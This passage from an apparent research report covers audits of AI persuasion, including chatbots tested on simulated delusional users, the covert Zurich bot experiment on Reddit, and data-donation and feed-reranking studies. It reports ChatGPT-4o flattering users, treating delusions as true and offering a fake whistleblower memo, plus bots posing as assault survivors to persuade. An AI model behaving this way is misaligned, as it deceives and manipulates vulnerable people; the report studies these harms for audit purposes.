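3. Two research assistants and an AI model graded the reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.
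4. The conversation continued until ChatGPT had replied 20 times.

The team repeated all 14 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat product, for a total of 56 conversations. The table shows the average combined strength of each type of behaviour per reply.

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
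| ChatGPT-4o, chat product | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat product | 2.3 | 3.2 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 scored slightly better through the API, although the difference in harmful behaviour was too small to be reliable. Auditors therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. An auditor who tested only the API would conclude that harmful behaviour fell by 85% between the two models, when it fell by 69% in the chat product.

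The models' behavior also changed over the course of a conversation, which a test with a single question would have missed. In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth reply and less often later, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more and more often as the conversation went on. In one conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o eventually offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, followed by a fake official denial.

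The audit was small. If a behaviour occurred in one of every 20 conversations, a sample of 14 would contain no examples of it about half the time (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49). The human graders also agreed only moderately, though the main results held whichever grader the team used. Because the simulated user was willing to be led into delusions, the scores don't measure how often ordinary users have such conversations.

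### What limits a scripted audit

Many chatbots remember details from earlier conversations and adapt to the user. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one test from affecting the next, so they couldn't study memory. An auditor could create some accounts with a history of left-wing questions and others with a history of right-wing ones, then ask them all about the same ballot measure. This would show whether the answers can differ, but an invented history is a poor substitute for the personal details a real user shares over months.

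API tests can also miss the effects of a company's hidden instructions, because researchers who use an API normally write the model's instructions themselves. If a company instructed only its chat product to favour a party, an API test would not detect the bias. A test of the chat product might reveal the bias but not its cause. Safety filters and other software can alter the replies too. OpenAI has announced that it may send sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a different model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does the same.

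Companies can also change a model without changing its name. When tested through the API in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By early October, under the same name, it showed more protective than harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, so a difference in testing methods probably doesn't explain the shift. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time.

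An auditor can watch for such changes by repeating the same questions regularly. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers to neutral voting questions favour one party, and an update raises this to 15%. The sample-size formula used earlier for experiments gives about

16 × 0.11 / 0.05² = 700 conversations

before the update and another 700 after it, where 0.11 is the variance of a yes-or-no result at these rates. A program could run these through an API quickly. Someone testing the chat product by hand, with 20 replies per conversation, would have to copy 14,000 replies each time. The most realistic test is therefore also the hardest to repeat often enough.

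### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI comments received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments.

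The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers admitted that they had not disclosed their use of AI (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). A second AI model had guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the bots could tailor their arguments (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*).

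PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported in its headline that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. That figure is weak evidence of AI's persuasive ability. People on this forum ask others to challenge their views, and a delta, which a user awards to a comment that changed their mind, doesn't show whether the change lasted. The bots could also invent whatever life story suited the argument, which an honest human can't do, so the comparison mixes the model's skill with the advantage of lying.

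The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators replied that "it is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". The software developer Simon Willison quotes both statements on his blog. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) also called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which they wrote for a coalition of independent technology researchers.

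The moderators are right that consent was possible. Lin and colleagues falsely told participants that their chatbot was neutral, but the participants knew they were in a study and learned the truth afterwards. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion for eight weeks on people they had recruited to use their chatbot. Neither method reproduces an ordinary Reddit discussion, but the added realism doesn't justify lying to strangers about sexual assault.

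Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. The forum's users were therefore harmed, and the public got no finding that others could check. Even a published result would have described only the researchers' own bots, not what any company's chatbot tells its users.

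### Levels of access to a model

Outsiders can learn more about a model if the developer gives them more than its replies.

| Level of access | What the auditor receives | What it adds to a persuasion audit |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Replies to the auditor's own messages | Shows how persuasive or one-sided the replies are |
| Added information | Word probabilities, hidden instructions or dated versions of the model | Reveals small biases, and helps explain a change |
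| Full weights | The numbers that make up the trained model, which the auditor can copy and run | Allows the auditor to keep one version, retrain it and test the cause of a behaviour |

Auditors can detect small biases much more easily if they can see a model's word probabilities. Before writing each word, or part of a word, a model calculates a probability for every option. Suppose an auditor asks it to name the better of two candidates, and the probability of naming the first rises from 50% to 51% after an update. With replies alone, the auditor would need about 40,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. If the developer provides the probabilities, one query to each version may be enough. Longer answers are harder to measure this way because a model can express the same bias in many different words.

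If auditors can see the hidden instructions, they can run the model with and without a suspicious line and compare the answers. With dated versions, they can compare the model before and after an update. Hackenburg and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed differed only in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers couldn't identify which part of the training had caused these changes.

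Training for user approval is a likely cause when a chatbot flatters people or confirms their beliefs. To test this, an auditor would need copies of the model from immediately before and after that training. The auditor could ask both copies the same political questions, stating an opinion before each one, and count how often each copy agrees. Volunteers could then talk to one copy or the other to test whether the training also made the model more persuasive. Comparing two finished products wouldn't isolate the effect of this training, because the developer may have changed many other things between them.

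Few outsiders can get such copies of a commercial model, but they can run similar experiments on models whose weights are public. Hackenburg and colleagues gave public models of different sizes identical training and found that a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion. They found no reliable relationship between computing power and persuasion among the companies' own finished models, whose training differed.

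The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. When this model chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the persuasive effect of a small public model rose from about 6 to 9 points, making the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Public weights therefore help auditors, but they also let a campaign build a persuasive chatbot that no developer can monitor.

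### Terms of service and protection for researchers

Anyone who tests a commercial model has to accept the developer's terms. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Several common restrictions could affect research on persuasion:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrict uses that undermine democratic processes, and Anthropic's rules on political campaigns are the most detailed.
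- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek prohibit using a chatbot to impersonate a human.
- Anthropic bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions.
- All five companies have rules against abusing the service, which often cover attempts to bypass safeguards.

There are good reasons for these rules, but they could prohibit useful experiments. Chen and colleagues had Claude tell some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The difference had no detectable effect on persuasion, which suggests that labelling a chatbot as AI would do little to protect people from its arguments. The November 2025 terms appear to forbid repeating that experiment.

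The models rarely enforce such limits. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, they argued for the assigned side in almost every conversation. The main risk for researchers is that a company might later close their accounts or take legal action. Davidson and colleagues studied only the written terms and did not interview researchers, so their work shows that the rules are unclear but not how many projects the rules have stopped.

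Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive subjects. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed a broader safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Both promises matter because a closed account can end an audit as effectively as a lawsuit. Any such protection should require consent from experiment participants, so that it wouldn't cover another study like the one in Zurich.

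The American PATA bill targets social media, and the EU right to access public data would cover ChatGPT's answers only if regulators treated them as public.

Developers' own programmes don't replace legal protection. Anthropic chose the groups that studied its usage data in 2026, and developers choose the outside evaluators who test their models under the EU's code of practice. A university team that isn't chosen can still test a chatbot as an ordinary customer, but the company can change its terms during the study.

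## Data collected with the consent of users

Users can see their own feeds and chats, so researchers can also ask them for data on what they saw. Researchers can then compare each user's data with their survey answers. The company doesn't choose the researchers or the questions. But the data cover only people who agree to take part, who may differ from those who refuse.

### How data donation works

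Data donation relies on privacy rights such as Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them without giving a reason. *Can't get enough data* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) describes similar rights in California and Brazil. Large platforms usually respond to these requests with a downloadable file.

Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, describe how researchers use these files. A typical study has five steps:

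1. Researchers recruit participants, often through a survey, and explain how to request the file.
2. Each participant requests it and waits, usually for a few days.
3. The participant downloads the file before it expires. In May 2024, Facebook and Instagram allowed four days.
4. The participant opens the file in a program such as Port, which runs on their own device, extracts the records the study needs and removes identifying details.
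5. The participant uploads the remaining data, and the researchers match it with the survey answers.

Because the filtering happens on the participant's device, the researchers never receive the rest of the file, which may contain private messages or locations.

Many people agree to donate their data but don't finish. For *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data* (2024), Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues asked more than 900 German Facebook users for their data. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded, according to Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. That is roughly 27% of everyone asked. Rodewald and colleagues put the usual rate at no more than 25% when researchers ask at the end of a survey. *How Much Data Should I Request* (2026) found that requesting a longer period of Facebook or Instagram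 data makes more people drop out, largely because the platform takes longer to deliver the file.

Donated data can show how views are distributed across users, which public view totals cannot. NORC's *Data Donation* describes an analysis in which 10% of the users who donated data from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had seen about half of all the gambling content.

### What the files leave out

Platforms design these files to satisfy a legal duty, and they make poor research data. Hase and colleagues identified 14 problems across 12 donation projects. Four of them particularly affect research on persuasion:

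- Some files have omitted exposure altogether. Facebook and Twitter files once left out the posts a user had seen, although newer ones include them.
- The files rarely show whether the platform recommended a video or a friend sent it.
- Platforms don't define their measurements. A video listed as "seen" may have played to the end or only appeared on the screen.
- YouTube's viewing history mixes advertisements with videos the user chose, so a researcher could mistake a campaign's paid reach for voters' interest.

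Some records are wrong. One Google file implied that a user had walked 200 kilometres in half an hour. A researcher can spot that error, but might not notice one in a record of which political videos someone watched. Notes on snurb.info about TikTok data donations report that repeated requests produced different datasets, so a single file may be incomplete.

### Browser extensions and screen recording

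A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a web browser. With permission, it can record each post that appears on a page, how long it stays on the screen and whether the user clicks on it. The researcher decides what to measure and doesn't have to wait for a platform to prepare a file. However, an extension can't recover what the user saw before installing it, and it may stop working when a platform redesigns its pages. *Social-Annotate* (2026) presents a "self-healing" extension intended to cope with such changes.

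Browser extensions work poorly on phones, where most social media use happens. Phone operating systems keep apps separate, so a research app can't normally read the feed inside TikTok or Instagram. Researchers can record the screen instead. Stanford University's Human Screenome Project has taken screenshots of volunteers' phones every five seconds and used software to extract the text and images.

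Screen recording captures content from any app, but that includes bank balances and private messages. At one screenshot every five seconds, someone who uses a phone for two hours daily produces 1,440 images a day. A panel of 1,000 such people would produce about 43 million a month, far too many for researchers to check by hand. iPhone users also have to start recordings themselves, which makes it hard to cover every moment of a long campaign.

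### Reordering X feeds without X's help

An extension can also change a feed, so outsiders can run experiments that once required a platform's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind, run on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans.

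For the first three days, the extension did not change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it sent the posts from each participant's "For You" feed to the researchers' server whenever the participant opened X. An AI model identified the political posts and checked them for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile. The server then returned the reordered feed, after a delay of about three seconds when the participant first opened it.

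The researchers ran two trials side by side, each with a control group whose feeds kept their original order.

| | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change to the feed | Moved hostile posts far down | Inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's politics |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | 91% lower | 23% higher |
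| Feelings towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) | 2.1 degrees warmer | 2.5 degrees colder |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer | 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of change in American partisan hostility. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two trials moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Participants with less hostile feeds also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, although the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

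The experiment shows causation because it randomly assigned which participants' feeds changed. Both groups had volunteered, installed the same extension and lived through the same campaign, so none of these factors can explain the difference between the groups. Participants are also unlikely to have guessed the answer the researchers wanted, since 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

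The researchers tested the effect of a type of content and couldn't see why X had selected those posts or what it had left out, so their experiment doesn't show how much hostility X itself causes. Each participant's feed also contained different posts. *Outer Limits* (2026) points out that researchers who rerank existing feeds don't control the wording of the posts, so they can't easily tell which message had the effect.

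The participants were also a narrow group. On one of the two recruitment services, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others were using phones or unsupported browsers. The researchers then excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political. They took their final measurement the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

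### Larger experiments published in 2026

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted compassionate posts or one that added reliable news. Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The main index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations.

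Three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. Chance could explain one of these changes, but probably not all three. The study found no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

Keeping volunteers for six months was difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the last survey had 3,739 responses. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. The extension couldn't change participants' phone feeds, so Stray and colleagues probably underestimated the effect the new rankings would have if a platform adopted them everywhere.

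A simpler experiment avoided most of the technical problems by using a setting that X already offered. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had previously used it. Neither change significantly affected polarisation.

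The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after switching it off. This matters for the 2020 election studies, in which Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no effect on attitudes. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a study that only removes an algorithm can miss the influence the algorithm has already had.

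The study's evidence for the conservative shift comes from only about 1,200 people, because just 24% of participants had started with the chronological feed. People who choose that setting may respond differently from those who don't. The researchers had even less data on exposure. They offered participants extra money to install an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, but only 784 did so at the start and 599 at the end.

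### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Platforms can obstruct a study even when its participants have consented. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a public database of political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why each one had reached them. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements left out much of this targeting information.

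In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project. They also lost access to CrowdTangle and to the research interface for Facebook's advertising archive.

Facebook argued that the extension scraped its service without permission and collected usernames, links to profiles and other information about people who had not installed it. It also said it was acting in line with its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Edelson and McCoy replied that they collected advertisements and advertisers' names, which were already public, and took nothing from volunteers' friends. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and supported their account. Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, a senior official at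 the Commission, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook's privacy argument was weak in this case, because someone who pays to show a political message to strangers can hardly expect it to stay private. The argument is stronger against an extension that copies a whole feed. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items that participants had seen, and on Facebook these could include posts by friends who didn't know about the study. Researchers can reduce the problem by deleting names before the data leaves the participant's device, or by keeping only political posts from public accounts.

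### Donated chat histories and WildChat

ChatGPT also lets users export their conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected these exports from 300 people through its own donation website. Participants received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional material such as uploaded files. The exports contained both sides of each conversation, the time and the model used. An auditor could therefore see what ChatGPT had told a voter in the weeks before an election, and ask the same person how they had voted.

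Other teams have recruited people through commercial services. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) gathered complete histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. Software removed names and contact details in each participant's browser before upload. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a company that pays people to share their data.

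People who do paid tasks online probably spend more time on computers than most chatbot users, and they may use chatbots for that work. People with the most embarrassing or distressing conversations also have the strongest reason to refuse to share them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found little difference between ChatGPT users who made a follow-up donation and those who didn't, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But the researchers could already see both groups' histories, so the comparison leaves out people who would never share one.

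From April 2023, WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded and published. It ran on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, and didn't require an account. By May 2024, it had collected about a million conversations.

WildChat's creators acknowledged that many of its users probably worked in technology, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a service that required registration. *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the WildChat conversations are single sessions. Researchers can study how a model responded to a political question, but they can't follow one person for several weeks or find out whether that person changed their mind. Donated histories are much better for studying gradual persuasion, although they may omit chats that the user deleted or held in temporary mode.

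### How a panel can miss a rare harm

Even a perfectly random panel may contain nobody who has suffered a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. Each panel member has a 99.9% chance of being unharmed, so the chance that a panel of 1,000 contains no harmed users is

0.999^1,000 = 0.37, or about 37%.

Researchers who found no cases could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the harm affected fewer than about 3 in 1,000 users. On a service with 100 million users, almost 300,000 could still be affected.

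The panel would need about 3,000 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmed person. If 27% of those invited completed a donation, as in the German study, researchers would have to invite about 11,000 people. They would expect to find three cases, far too few to study what the conversations had in common.

Self-selection can make this worse. If harmed users are half as likely to donate as everyone else, their rate in the panel falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the chance that the panel includes none of them rises to 61%. Weighting can't correct for people who aren't in the panel. Keusch and colleagues found that people who trusted researchers were more likely to donate, so a panel may underrepresent people who have come to distrust universities, perhaps because of what they saw online.

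For rare harms, researchers can instead recruit people who report having been harmed and compare their histories with those of similar users who weren't. Zhao and colleagues recommend donated data for such case-control studies because the histories include the period before the harm. Such a study could show that the harmed group had longer conversations or received more flattering replies. It couldn't show how common the harm is, and researchers would have to consider whether people already in distress had sought out those conversations.

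### Other people's privacy and users' expectations

A donor can consent only for themselves. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to persuade a brother to change his vote may describe the brother's job, illness and political views. Software can delete his name, but a relative might still recognise him. Donors may also have pasted emails or uploaded documents that belong to other people.

Researchers can protect these people by collecting less data, but they may then lose evidence they need. Dona, a tool for donating messages from services such as WhatsApp, keeps the time and length of each message and discards the text. Zhao and colleagues consider this a strong design for studying patterns of contact. But researchers need the text to find out whether a chatbot misled someone, and they should keep it in a secure environment.

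ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, had less protection. It was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other personal details, according to Tran, Lu and colleagues in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*.

The same paper reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated chats as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages. Each participant also judged 30 invented cases of data sharing, which varied in seven ways, including who received the conversations and why.

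Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details slightly raised ratings of appropriateness. Sharing data without telling the user lowered the average rating by about 4 points out of 100, and leaving in personal details lowered it by 2. Even with all three safeguards, the estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral point of 50. The recipient and purpose had no detectable effect, so sharing data with university researchers was rated about the same as sharing it with large technology companies, and sharing it to study AI's risks about the same as sharing it for advertising.

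Auditors could ask for less than a full history and give users more control over what they share. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), adults in Switzerland tried a chatbot and could then choose how their data would be used before deciding whether to donate it. Auditors could offer similar control over real chats. A program on the user's device could select only the conversations about an election and let the user read them before deciding whether to send them.
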